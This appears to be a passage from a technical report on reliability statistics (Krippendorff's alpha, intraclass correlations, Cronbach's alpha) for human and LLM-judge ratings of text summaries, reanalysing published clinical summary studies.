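| Interval (ordered, with equal steps) | $(a-b)^2$ |

The nominal function treats ratings of 1 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 4 and 5, while the interval function treats the first disagreement as 16 times as large as the second. Krippendorff also gives functions for ratio scales, circular scales such as the time of day, and scales with two poles, which evaluators of summaries are unlikely to need.

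The ordinal function counts the scores in the pool that lie between *a* and *b*, adds half of those at *a* and half of those at *b*, and squares the total. In Krippendorff's main example, four observers assign values from 1 to 5 to 12 units, and the pool contains nine 1s, thirteen 2s, ten 3s, five 4s and three 5s. For 1 and 2, the total is half of 9 plus half of 13, or 11, so the squared distance is 121. For 4 and 5, it is half of 5 plus half of 3, or 4, so the squared distance is 16.

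This amounts to replacing each score with its rank in the pool, with equal scores sharing a rank, and then using squared differences between the ranks (own algebra). The distance between neighboring scores is therefore larger when those scores are more common. When raters give most summaries a 4 or a 5, as they often do with recent models, disagreement between those two scores counts heavily, while disagreement about whether a bad summary deserves a 1 or a 2 counts very little. An evaluator who cares most about catching bad summaries may not want this weighting.

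Some software simplifies the ordinal function. In the paper introducing his R package, *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), Hughes lists the squared difference for ordinal scores, assuming that neighbouring ranks are equally far apart. This makes the ordinal and interval versions identical. The kripp.alpha function in the R package irr follows Krippendorff's definition. For Krippendorff's main example, it gives 0.815 for the ordinal version, matching his own calculation, and 0.849 for the interval version, as shown in the online text *Krippendorff's Alpha*. An evaluator who reports an ordinal alpha should therefore name the software.

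The choice of distance function can change the result considerably. The six-by-four scores give an alpha of −0.06 with nominal distances, 0.11 with ordinal and 0.15 with interval. Replacing the squared difference with the absolute difference is not a good idea because Hughes found that it makes the estimates much too low, even though it would make the coefficient less sensitive to a few extreme scores.

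### The link to the intraclass correlation

The interval version is very close to ICC(1,1), the single-score coefficient for a one-way design. Hayes and Krippendorff mention that with two observers it equals the original intraclass correlation, which Karl Pearson and colleagues published in 1901. (The two differ by a small correction for sample size.) Hughes gives a fuller account, starting from the one-way model, which counts severity as error. The share of variance due to the summaries can be written as

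$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{summary}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

This has the same form as 1 − $D_o$/$D_e$. WMS estimates the error variance in the numerator, and the variance of the pooled scores estimates the total variance in the denominator. Krippendorff's alpha and ICC(1,1) therefore estimate the same quantity under this model.

Their values still differ slightly, and with complete data we can work out by how much (the rest of this derivation is own algebra). The sums of squares between and within summaries add up to the total, so with *n* summaries and *k* raters the variance of the pooled scores is

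$$\frac{(n-1)\,BMS + n(k-1)\,WMS}{nk-1}$$

Putting this into the formula 1 − WMS / (pooled variance) and simplifying gives

$$\text{Krippendorff's alpha} = \frac{BMS - WMS}{BMS + \frac{n}{n-1}(k-1)\,WMS}$$

For the six-by-four example, this is 4.98 / (11.24 + 1.2 × 3 × 6.26) = 0.15. ICC(1,1) has the same formula without the factor *n*/(*n* − 1). The factor makes the denominator larger, so Krippendorff's alpha is a little closer to zero than ICC(1,1), unless both are 0 or 1. With six summaries, the factor is 1.2 and the coefficients differ by 0.018. With 100 summaries and the same mean squares, the factor would be 1.01 and the difference 0.001.

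The factor arises because Krippendorff's alpha compares pairs of scores for the same summary with all 276 pairs in the pool, while ICC(1,1) compares them only with pairs from different summaries. The pool includes 36 same-summary pairs, which don't measure how much summaries differ. Across the remaining 240 pairs, the average squared distance is 15.02, and 1 − 12.53/15.02 = 0.17, which is exactly ICC(1,1).

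On a large dataset, Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences as distances is almost the same as a one-way ICC, though evaluators often report the two as separate pieces of evidence. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) presents a method for choosing which texts people should score to check an LLM judge, and tests it on four measures of reliability: the ICC, Krippendorff's alpha and two rank correlations. If the ICC and alpha take the forms above, success on one nearly guarantees success on the other. With a two-way ICC or another distance function, they can differ much more.

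Alpha's link to ICC(1,1) requires squared differences between numbers. The ordinal version has a similar relation to ICC(1,1), but computed on the scores' ranks in the pool instead of the scores themselves. For nominal data, Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, concedes that nobody can say precisely which population property alpha estimates. He still considers alpha a measure of agreement, and compares it to the general factor of intelligence, which psychologists define as whatever the tests measure.

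### Bias in small samples

Because the pool includes pairs from the same summary, the expected disagreement is on average too small, and Krippendorff's alpha is too low. Hughes simulated normally distributed scores for three designs with 64 scores each and recorded the largest bias as a percentage of the true value. The last column of the table shows the percentage of pairs in the pool that come from the same summary (own calculation). These pairs can lower the coefficient by at most this percentage, and the reduction approaches this limit when true reliability is close to zero.

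| Design | Largest bias in Hughes's simulations | Pairs from the same summary |
|---|---|---|
| 16 summaries, 4 raters | Nearly 10% | 5% |
| 8 summaries, 8 raters | About 15% | 11% |
| 4 summaries, 16 raters | About 30% | 24% |

The pairs account for most of the bias in the two smaller sets of summaries. The rest probably arises because ICC(1,1) is itself too low on average in small samples.

Hughes describes the bias as growing with the number of raters, but his designs keep the total number of scores fixed, so adding raters also reduces the number of summaries. The number of summaries matters far more. With 16 raters and 16 summaries, only 6% of pairs of scores come from the same summary, compared with 20% with four raters and four summaries (own calculation). An evaluator with a fixed budget can reduce the bias by having fewer people score more summaries.

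Hughes recommends replacing the usual estimate with ICC(1,1) when there are many more summaries than raters, as in most evaluations of summaries. When there are more raters than summaries, he prefers an estimate with a further correction. In Krippendorff's main example, the change only raises the nominal value from 0.743 to 0.756. Version 2.0 of Hughes's R package offers both estimates, so two evaluators could report Krippendorff's alpha for the six-by-four scores as 0.15 and 0.17 without either making a mistake.

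The estimated ICC of a mean of several scores is also biased downward. *Measured or Real?* (2026), a paper on measurements that researchers derive from models, gives an exact formula for this bias. With *n* units and a true reliability of $\rho$, the estimate is too low by $2(1-\rho)/(n-3)$ on average. If the true reliability is 0.80, the average estimate is 0.67 with six summaries and 0.79 with 30 (own calculation). Neither bias is likely to matter once an evaluation includes several dozen summaries.

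### One rater's score, severity and the number of raters

Like ICC(1,1), Krippendorff's alpha measures the reliability of one rater's score, not of a mean, because the observed disagreement is a distance between two single scores. It also counts differences in severity between raters as disagreement. In the six-by-four example, removing these differences by shifting each rater's scores so that all four raters have the same average raises Krippendorff's alpha from 0.15 to 0.73 (own calculation), close to the 0.71 of ICC(3,1), which ignores severity.

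Like ICC(1,1), Krippendorff's alpha ignores that the same four raters scored every summary, so it is lower than ICC(2,1), which is 0.29. Alpha treats raters as interchangeable by design, because Hayes and Krippendorff want a coefficient that does not depend on who did the scoring.

Alpha alone cannot show whether a low value comes from a rater who is consistently harsh or from less regular disagreement. Krippendorff's *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) proposes separate measures of the two to use alongside alpha. These can help an evaluator decide what to fix, because clearer instructions may correct a rater's harshness but will not prevent occasional mistakes. With numerical scores, comparing the raters' averages is a simpler first check.

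Differences in reviewers' severity may explain only part of the gap between Krippendorff's alpha and an intraclass correlation. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), reviewers rated the output of AI systems on seven qualities. The ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha was 0.443 and ICC(3,*k*) was 0.888. The paper attributes the difference to reviewers who consistently score higher or lower than others, which lowers Krippendorff's alpha but not ICC(3,*k*). That is true, but ICC(3,*k*) also measures the reliability of the reviewers' mean score instead of a single reviewer's score. With ten reviewers, averaging alone would be enough to raise a reliability of 0.443 to 0.888 (own calculation with the Spearman-Brown formula).

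Adding raters does not in itself raise Krippendorff's alpha. The number of raters, *k*, appears in the formula with mean squares, but BMS also grows with *k*, and the two effects nearly cancel out, leaving only the small downward bias. Hayes and Krippendorff made this one of their criteria for a good coefficient, and say that it disproves the common belief that reliability is harder to achieve with more observers. A new rater who is as consistent as the others leaves the expected value about the same, while a careless one lowers it.

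More raters make the reliability estimate more precise. *Measured or Real?* gives an example for ICCs of single scores, with 1,000 units and a true reliability of 0.5. The standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.024 with two scores per unit to 0.016 with four, but the reliability stays at 0.5.

Krippendorff's alpha can measure the reliability of mean scores if the researcher averages the ratings before calculating it. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) had two sets of crowd workers rate the similarity of 353 word pairs on a scale from 1 to 10, with 13 judgments per pair in each set. Alpha was 0.574 when they compared one judgment per pair from each set and 0.940 when they compared the two sets' average judgments for each pair. This procedure requires a second panel of raters, which few evaluations of summaries have.

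## Cronbach's alpha

The psychologist Lee Cronbach published his coefficient in 1951 for tests made up of many questions, called items. Each person taking the test gets a score on every item, and Cronbach's alpha estimates how reliable the total score is. The formula works on any complete table of scores, whatever the columns represent. An evaluator of summaries can therefore use either raters or attributes as the columns, but the results measure different things. In a small example below, the same ratings give an alpha of 0 with raters as columns and 1.00 with attributes as columns.

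### The formula and its origin

For a table with *k* columns,

$$\text{Cronbach's alpha} = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j^2}{s_T^2}\right)$$

where $s_j^2$ is the variance of column *j* and $s_T^2$ is the variance of the row totals. If the columns are uncorrelated, the variance of the totals is simply the sum of the column variances, so the fraction is 1 and Cronbach's alpha is 0. If the columns rise and fall together, the totals spread out more and the fraction shrinks. When all the columns are identical, the fraction is 1/*k*, and the factor in front brings the result up to exactly 1.

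Researchers had often estimated a test's reliability by splitting it in half and comparing people's scores on the two halves, but the estimate depended on how they split it. Cronbach (1951), in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests*, showed that his formula, alpha, gives the average of the estimates from all possible splits. Kuder and Richardson's older coefficient for items marked right or wrong is a special case of alpha, so alpha also works for yes-or-no checklists.

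In a commentary on the article, Cronbach (1978) explained that he had chosen the name "alpha" because he planned a series of companion coefficients. Alpha described the consistency of persons over items on a single occasion. Changing the roles of persons, items and occasions would have produced five more coefficients, but he never wrote the papers on them.

### Raters as columns

In the six-by-four example, the variances of the four raters' scores are 2.67, 2.70, 2.67 and 6.27, which add up to 14.30. The totals for the six summaries are 24, 12, 26, 16, 30 and 19, with a variance of 44.97. Therefore,

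$$\text{Cronbach's alpha} = \frac{4}{3}\left(1-\frac{14.30}{44.97}\right) = 0.91$$

ICC(3,4) is also 0.91, and it always equals Cronbach's alpha when the raters are the columns. Shrout and Fleiss state this without proof, but it follows from the mean squares (own algebra).

A summary's total is *k* times its average, so the variance of the totals is $k^2$ times the variance of the averages. The mean square between summaries (BMS) is *k* times the variance of the averages, which means that

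$$s_T^2 = k\,BMS$$

Each column variance uses deviations from that rater's own average, so differences in severity drop out. Only the variation between summaries and the residual remain. Their sums of squares are (*n* − 1)BMS and (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1)EMS, and dividing by *n* − 1 gives

$$\sum s_j^2 = BMS + (k-1)\,EMS$$

For the example, these expressions give 4 × 11.24 = 44.97 and 11.24 + 3 × 1.02 = 14.30, allowing for rounding. Substituting both into Cronbach's formula gives

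$$\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{BMS+(k-1)\,EMS}{k\,BMS}\right) = \frac{BMS-EMS}{BMS} = 1-\frac{EMS}{BMS}$$

which is the formula for ICC(3,*k*). Bravo and Potvin (1991) discuss this identity in *Estimating the Reliability of Continuous Measures with Cronbach's Alpha or the Intraclass Correlation Coefficient*, as do de Vet and colleagues (2017) in *Spearman-Brown Prophecy Formula and Cronbach's Alpha*. A paper that reports both coefficients for the same raters and summaries has therefore reported one result twice. Feldt's confidence interval for Cronbach's alpha also serves for ICC(3,*k*).

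SOCR's *Scientific Methods for Health Sciences*, teaching material from the University of Michigan, gives another version of Cronbach's formula:

$$\text{Cronbach's alpha} = \frac{k\,\bar{c}}{\bar{v}+(k-1)\,\bar{c}}$$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the average column variance and $\bar{c}$ is the average covariance between two columns, a measure of how much they vary together. In the example, $\bar{c}$ is 2.56, the same as the estimated variance between summaries, and $\bar{v}$ is 3.58. Dividing $\bar{c}$ by $\bar{v}$ gives 0.71, which is ICC(3,1), the consistency of a single rater. The rest of the formula converts this to the reliability of the mean of four raters (own calculation).

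When the columns are raters, Cronbach's alpha measures the consistency of the panel's average scores, not their agreement. The corresponding value for agreement, ICC(2,4), is only 0.62.

With four raters, alpha is the average of the split-half coefficients over the three ways to divide the raters into two pairs. The coefficients here are 0.93, 0.93 and 0.88, which average 0.91 (own calculation). Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, points out that this average equals alpha exactly only if the split-half formula allows the two halves to have different standard deviations, as the formula used here does.

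Some programs also print a standardised version, which replaces the covariances with correlations and so gives every column the same spread. For the six-by-four example it is 0.93 (own calculation). Cortina recommends it only if the researcher standardises the columns before summing them. An evaluator who averages the raw scores should report the ordinary version, because rater 4's scores vary most and so have the most influence on that average.

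### Attributes as columns

Suppose that two raters score four summaries on three attributes, and that each rater gives a summary the same score on all three.

| Summary | Rater A, on every attribute | Rater B, on every attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |

To check the instrument, an evaluator puts the three attributes in columns and each rating sheet (one rater's scores for one summary) in its own row. The table has eight rows and three identical columns. Each column has a variance of 1.43, and the row totals have a variance of 12.86, so Cronbach's alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 4.29/12.86) = 1.00.

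But the raters' scores are uncorrelated. For each attribute, BMS and EMS are both 1.67, so ICC(3,1) is 0. Cronbach's alpha with the two raters as columns is also 0. All values were calculated for this report.

Psychologists call this reliance on a general impression a halo effect. The headline Cronbach's alpha of 0.879 in the study of clinical summaries measures internal consistency, so it is not evidence that the physicians agreed.

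Conversely, suppose the columns above are the true scores for two unrelated attributes, accuracy and brevity, and both raters report them exactly. The raters then agree perfectly, but Cronbach's alpha across the two attributes is 0.

If one of these raters gives two points more than the other on both attributes, Cronbach's alpha across the attributes rises from 0 to 0.62 (own calculation). The lenient rater's sheets have high scores in both columns and the harsh rater's have low ones, so the columns vary together even though the attributes are still unrelated within each rater's scores. Pooling sheets from several raters can therefore make a difference in severity look like internal consistency. Calculating alpha separately for each rater avoids this but doesn't remove halo effects.

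Revelle and Condon (2018), in *Reliability from α to ω*, describe a similar difficulty with personality questionnaires. A person's answers on one day reflect a passing mood as well as lasting traits, and researchers need repeated measurements to separate them. Likewise, an evaluator needs other raters to separate one rater's general impression from the quality of a summary.

Attributes must also be scored in the same direction. If 5 is the best score for fluency but the worst for "contains errors", the evaluator has to reverse one of the scales before calculating alpha. In SOCR's example, a ten-item scale completed by 27 patients had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.18 because one item was scored in the opposite direction from the others. Reversing that item raised alpha to 0.38.

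### Criticisms

Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of columns. Cortina shows that a value of 0.80 requires an average correlation between items of 0.57 on a three-item scale, but only 0.28 on a ten-item scale. If the attributes of a rubric correlate at 0.30 on average, standardised alpha is 0.63 for a rubric with four attributes, like SummEval's, and 0.77 for one with eight, like the hospital-call study's (own calculation).

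Many researchers treat an alpha of 0.70 as a pass mark, and SOCR rates values from 0.7 to 0.9 as good and those below 0.5 as unacceptable. On that scale, adding four attributes would turn an acceptable rubric into a good one, even if the attributes were no more closely related. Cortina objects to fixed thresholds because the reliability a test needs depends on the decision it informs. The Scholastic Aptitude Test, used for university admissions, is reliable enough to distinguish a score of 750 from 450, but not 750 from 749.

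A total of more columns usually contains proportionally less error, so the increase is not a flaw in itself. Cortina accepts Cronbach's alpha as a sound measure of that proportion. But it is a mistake to read a high value as evidence that the individual columns are closely related.

A high value also doesn't show that the attributes measure one thing. Cortina calculated Cronbach's alpha for hypothetical scales whose items fell into uncorrelated groups, with correlations of 0.70 between items in the same group. It was 0.85 for 12 items in two groups and 0.84 for 18 items in three groups. Cortina also cites a 1977 simulation by Green, Lissitz and Mulaik of a ten-item test with five unrelated underlying factors. Cronbach's alpha was 0.81, even though a third of the item pairs were uncorrelated.

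Another of Cortina's examples compares two sets of four items, about as many as a typical rubric has. In the first set, every pair of items correlates at 0.30. In the second, the items form two pairs that each correlate at 0.70, and all other correlations are 0.10. Standardised alpha is 0.63 for both sets. The second set could be a rubric on which fluency correlates strongly with coherence, and accuracy with completeness, but well-written summaries are hardly more accurate than others. Readers could see this pattern in a list of the six correlations but not in a total score.

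Cronbach advised researchers to divide any test that contains distinct subtests before using the formula. He considered alpha a suitable index of how strongly one common factor dominates a test, except when the test is very short, as most rubrics for summaries are. Zakariya (2022), in *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research*, found that researchers in that field still commonly take a high alpha as proof that a test measures a single construct.

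Cronbach's alpha equals reliability only if the raters' scores are essentially tau-equivalent, meaning that any two raters' true scores differ only by a constant. Some raters can be harsher or more careless than others, but a given improvement in a summary must raise every rater's score by the same number of points, apart from random error.

Suppose that one rater gives three summaries 1, 3 and 5 and another gives them 2, 3 and 4. If both follow the summaries' true quality exactly, their total contains no error and its reliability is 1. Cronbach's alpha is only 0.89, however, because the second rater uses half as much of the scale (own calculation). *Thanks coefficient alpha, we'll take it from here* (2018) argues that violations of alpha's assumptions often make measures look less reliable than they are.

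### The case for continued use

Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, a sequel to an earlier article by Sijtsma on Cronbach's alpha, reply that a coefficient can be useful without equalling reliability. If the errors in different columns are uncorrelated, the true value of Cronbach's alpha cannot exceed the reliability of the total. It is a lower bound, so a high value is good news about the test even when the columns are not tau-equivalent. (An estimate from a small sample can still be too high by chance.)

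They also reject the charge that correlated errors can push Cronbach's alpha above reliability, arguing that the theory behind the lower bound excludes such errors. Whether this helps an evaluator depends on what counts as the true score. In the halo example, each rater's impression affects the marks for all three attributes. If that impression is part of a rating sheet's true score, 1.00 is correct, because each sheet's three marks match perfectly. If the true score is the quality of the summary, the impression is an error shared by all three columns, and 1.00 is far too high. Evaluators almost always want to measure summary quality, so the lower bound offers little protection against overestimating reliability when attributes are the columns.

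*Many Issues in Reliability* (2015) also answers the complaint about tests that measure several things. It argues that dimensionality and reliability are separate matters, because reliability concerns how much the scores would change if researchers repeated the measurement under identical circumstances. A rubric that combines fluency and accuracy could therefore produce a highly repeatable total. However, Cronbach's alpha falls further below reliability as the data depart further from a single dimension. Cortina cautions that a repeatable total may still be impossible to interpret, and he recommends checking for a single dominant factor before using Cronbach's alpha to measure its strength.

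In *Rejoinder* (2021), Sijtsma and Pfadt add that the choice between reliability methods matters little if researchers construct the test soundly. That is reasonable for methods that estimate the reliability of the same total, but it doesn't extend to choosing whether raters or attributes are the columns.

Cronbach regarded the items in a test as a random sample from a larger pool, and alpha as an estimate of the correlation between two tests drawn from that pool. The BMJ's *Statistics notes* explains alpha in the same way. *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* quotes one of Cronbach's later texts, in which he rejected the textbook claim that alpha is a lower bound and called the small downward discrepancy behind that claim "of no consequence".

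This interpretation suits raters well. If an evaluator recruited four more people from the same pool, the new panel's average scores should correlate with the old panel's at about the value of Cronbach's alpha. It suits attributes less well, because a rubric's designer chooses attributes such as accuracy and fluency deliberately rather than drawing them at random.

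## Why one attribute scored 0.79 and 0.39: averaging over raters

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.791, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.394 and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.791 for ratings of accuracy. The ICC and Cronbach's alpha measure the reliability of five physicians' average score, while Krippendorff's alpha measures the reliability of a single physician's score. This difference accounts for about nine tenths of the gap.

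### The study

The instrument, PDSQI-9 for short, is a form with nine attributes. Raters score eight of them on five-point scales: cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct and synthesized (meaning the summary combines the facts into a coherent picture). The ninth, stigmatizing language, is a yes-or-no question, and the study's reliability table covers only the other eight.

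The researchers used notes from 200 patients at UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin and Illinois. Each patient had three to five earlier visits, which one of three language models (GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B or Llama 3-8B) summarized for a doctor about to see the patient. The researchers prompted the models to make mistakes in some summaries, so the set contained both good and bad ones.

Seven physicians, who differed in specialty and seniority, trained on the form and completed 779 evaluations, each taking about ten minutes. If all seven had rated every summary, there would have been 1,400 evaluations, so each summary received about four on average (own calculation). The reliability table uses five raters.

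The deliberate mistakes increase the variance between summaries, which raises every coefficient in the table. A hospital that used the same form to check a single competent model would probably get lower values, even if its physicians were equally careful.

The researchers used ICC(3,*k*), which measures the consistency of the raters' mean score. Cronbach's alpha for a single attribute must treat the raters as its items, so it equals ICC(3,*k*). The published values agree to three decimals in seven of the eight rows. They should agree in all eight if both come from the same complete set of ratings, so the exception is probably a misprint or a small difference in the data. Either way, the study has only two distinct measures of reliability for each attribute, Krippendorff's alpha and ICC(3,*k*).

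### The Spearman-Brown formula

To compare ICC(3,*k*) with Krippendorff's alpha, we first have to convert it to the reliability of a single rater. The formula for this is named after Charles Spearman and William Brown, who published it separately in 1910. It is easiest to derive from the ratio of summary variance to error variance. If $R_1$ is the reliability of one rater's score, then

$$\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{summary}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

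Averaging the scores of *k* raters divides only the error variance by *k*, so it multiplies the ratio by *k*. The reliability of the mean, $R_k$, therefore satisfies

$$\frac{R_k}{1-R_k} = k\,\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}$$

Solving for each reliability in turn gives the formula in both directions:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,R_1}{1+(k-1)\,R_1} \qquad\qquad R_1 = \frac{R_k}{k-(k-1)\,R_k}$$

For accuracy, the ratio for the mean of five physicians is 0.791/0.209 = 3.78. Dividing this by 5 gives a ratio of 0.757 for one physician, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.757/1.757 = 0.43 (own calculation).

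Stepping down in this way is exact. The ratio is (BMS − EMS)/EMS for ICC(3,*k*) and (BMS − EMS)/(*k* EMS) for ICC(3,1), so dividing the first by *k* gives the second, and therefore the same ICC(3,1) that the researchers would have calculated from the same table. In the six-by-four example, stepping down turns 0.91 back into 0.71.

Predicting the reliability of a larger or smaller panel is less certain, because the formula assumes that the other raters are as reliable as the present ones and that all of them err independently. Raters who discuss their scores first are likely to share some errors, and in that case averaging removes less error than the formula predicts.

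Under those assumptions, the reliability of the accuracy scores would be 0.60 with two physicians, 0.69 with three and 0.88 with ten. Reaching 0.90 would take twelve physicians, or two hours of their combined time per summary if each spent ten minutes on it (own calculations).

In the six-by-four example, the formula links one agreement value to the other (0.29 and 0.62) and one consistency value to the other (0.71 and 0.91). It can't convert consistency into agreement, such as 0.91 into 0.29, because that also requires knowing the variance due to rater severity.

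It also requires the right number of raters. A reader who knew only that seven physicians took part, and so divided by seven, would get 0.35 for accuracy instead of 0.43.

### Reliability for each attribute

The next table gives the reliability of the mean of five raters, the single-rater value calculated from it, and the published Krippendorff's alpha. The five-rater values are approximate to within about 0.01, so recalculating the single-rater values from them can give a different last digit.

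| Attribute | Mean of five raters, ICC(3,5) | One rater, ICC(3,1) (own calculation) | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Cited | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Comprehensible | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Organized | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Succinct | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Synthesized | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Thorough | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Useful | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

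For accuracy, the original gap of 0.40 shrinks to 0.04. In six of the other rows, the single-rater ICC is also slightly higher than Krippendorff's alpha, by 0.01 to 0.03. We would expect a small difference in this direction if the physicians differed slightly in severity. Synthesized is the only attribute for which Krippendorff's alpha is higher, which may be related to the rating scale or missing ratings.

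The close match also supports the figure of five raters. If there were seven, all eight single-rater ICCs would be lower than Krippendorff's alpha (own calculation), which would be odd because differences in rater severity don't lower these ICCs.

Averaging raises some reliabilities more than others. With five raters, the difference between the two ICCs is largest, at 0.38, when one rater's reliability is about 0.31, and it shrinks towards zero as that reliability approaches 0 or 1 (own calculation). Accuracy's single-rater reliability is near 0.31, which is why its two coefficients look so contradictory. Averaging made much less difference to the ratings of whether a summary cited its sources, because the physicians already agreed well on them.

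An evaluator should choose the column based on who will do the scoring later. If the same number of physicians, five, will always rate each summary and the hospital will use their average, 0.79 is the right figure for accuracy, provided that differences in the physicians' severity don't matter. If one physician will check each summary, the relevant reliability is around 0.4, and more than half of the variance in the accuracy scores is error.

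### The overall values

For the whole form, the study reports an ICC of 0.867, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575 and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.879. Converting the ICC from an average of five raters to a single rater gives 0.57, almost the same as Krippendorff's alpha. If Cronbach's alpha was also calculated with raters as the columns, the same conversion gives 0.59 (own calculations).

The overall Krippendorff's alpha is well above 0.43, the average for the eight attributes, and only Cited and Succinct have higher values. Stacking the attributes in one long table could have raised it, as it did in the earlier example with two attributes. The paper does not state which rows it used for the overall figures, so this is a guess.

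It is also unclear what the Cronbach's alpha of 0.879 measures. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* presents it as a measure of internal consistency and pairs it with a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying qualities that could explain the correlations between the attributes. The analysis found four, which the researchers identified as organization, clarity, accuracy and utility. Together they explained 58% of the variance.

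The largest eigenvalue from that analysis, 2.648, can be used to check the 0.879 because it sets an upper limit on Cronbach's alpha for the same data. Suppose we rescale the eight attributes so that each has a variance of 1. The largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, $\lambda$, is the greatest variance that any weighted total of the attributes can have when the squared weights add up to 1. In an ordinary total, every attribute has a weight of 1, so the squared weights add up to 8 and the variance of the total is at most 8 × 2.648 = 21.2.

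Cronbach's formula divides the sum of the separate variances, which is 8, by the variance of the total. The result is at least 8/21.2, or 1/$\lambda$, and therefore

$$\text{Cronbach's alpha} \le \frac{8}{7}\left(1-\frac{1}{2.648}\right) = 0.71$$

The limit also applies without rescaling. The total of the raw scores is the sum of the rescaled scores, each weighted by its attribute's standard deviation. Its variance is at most $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. These squares are the separate variances, so the fraction is again at least 1/$\lambda$ (own derivation).

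A Cronbach's alpha of 0.879 would require an eigenvalue of at least 4.33 and an average correlation of 0.48 between the rescaled attributes, but an eigenvalue of 2.648 allows an average correlation of no more than 0.24 (own calculations).

Before calculating eigenvalues, some factor analysis programs remove the variance that each attribute does not share with the others. If 2.648 was calculated this way, the eigenvalue of the full correlation matrix could be higher, but by no more than 1. The limit would then be 0.83 (own calculation), which is still below 0.879.

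The 0.879 therefore can't describe the attributes in the data used for the factor analysis, though it may describe them in other data. The factor analysis had only 118 rows, but there were 779 evaluations. If the researchers calculated Cronbach's alpha from all the rating sheets, halo effects and differences in severity between raters could have made the attributes look more closely related.

Alternatively, the columns may have been raters, as they must have been for the single attributes. The 0.879 would then be another measure of the physicians' consistency, which would explain why it is so close to the ICC of 0.867. This reading is uncertain because the two values should be equal if they come from the same complete table, and because the paper presents the 0.879 as evidence about the attributes.

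The research team's terms are not always reliable. In a follow-up study, *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe the ICC of 0.867 as evidence of internal consistency in the introduction and of inter-rater reliability in the methods.

Attributes that reflect four separate qualities should not correlate strongly, so an internal consistency of 0.71 or less would not be a fault in the form. It would be a reason to report the attributes separately instead of relying on a total, since a hospital may want to know that a summary is well organized but inaccurate.

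### LLM judges

The follow-up study tested language models as replacements for the physicians, using 40 of the 200 summaries. For each score, the researchers compared the median of the physicians' ratings with the median of seven runs of the same model. They again used ICC(3,*k*), this time with *k* = 2 because there were only two columns.

| Judge | Reported ICC(3,2) | One column, ICC(3,1) (own calculation) | Krippendorff's alpha |
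|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3-mini, with five examples | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Three-agent system using GPT-o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, without examples | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Croxford and colleagues included Krippendorff's alpha because it makes different assumptions about raters' behaviour and chance agreement. In the first four rows, though, nearly all of the difference between alpha and ICC(3,*k*) comes from averaging two columns. Mixtral 8x22B is the exception because it typically scored a point higher than the physicians, which Krippendorff's alpha counts as disagreement and ICC(3,*k*) ignores.

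In this design, 0.82 is the reliability of a score that averages the physicians' median with the model's. A hospital that adopted the model to replace the physicians as raters would have no use for that average. The 0.69 is more relevant because it measures how consistent the model's median is with the physicians'.

GPT-o3-mini's 0.82 and the physicians' 0.87 can't be compared directly, because the first is for the mean of two medians and the second is for the mean of five individual physicians' scores. The paper nevertheless concludes that the model's reliability is comparable to that of human experts, and *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) cites it as having found human-level agreement. Converting both figures to the reliability of a single score gives 0.69 for the model and 0.57 for the physicians, but this comparison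 is also unfair. A median of several scores contains less random error than one physician's score, so the model was compared with a steadier target than the physicians were when compared with one another.

The researchers also replaced each physician in turn with GPT-o3-mini and found no significant change in the ICC. This is a better test because it treats the model as one rater among several, but it is not very sensitive when the coefficient describes the mean of a large panel. If seven raters each have a reliability of 0.57, their mean has a reliability of 0.90. Replacing one of them with a rater who scores at random, with the same spread, would lower the coefficient only to 0.83 (own calculation).

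Averaging can also affect studies that run one model several times to see whether it repeats its scores. Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, had four models score 122 medical students' summaries of patient cases five times each. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, had ICCs of at least 0.88, but its Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement on categories, was only 0.32 to 0.52. If the ICCs are for the mean of five runs, 0.88 corresponds to 0.59 for one run (own calculation). Averaging would then explain much of the gap between the ICCs and kappa. Some of the rest may arise because Fleiss' kappa counts near misses on the three-point scales as full disagreements.

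### Panels of clinicians

Averaging has a larger effect when there are more raters. Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, asked 31 Belgian clinicians to check 30 summaries of hospital discharge letters. The clinicians answered 94 yes-or-no questions about each summary, 61 on its layout and 33 on its content, and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 4. The ICC for the yes-or-no questions was 0.945, but the median Cohen's kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36.

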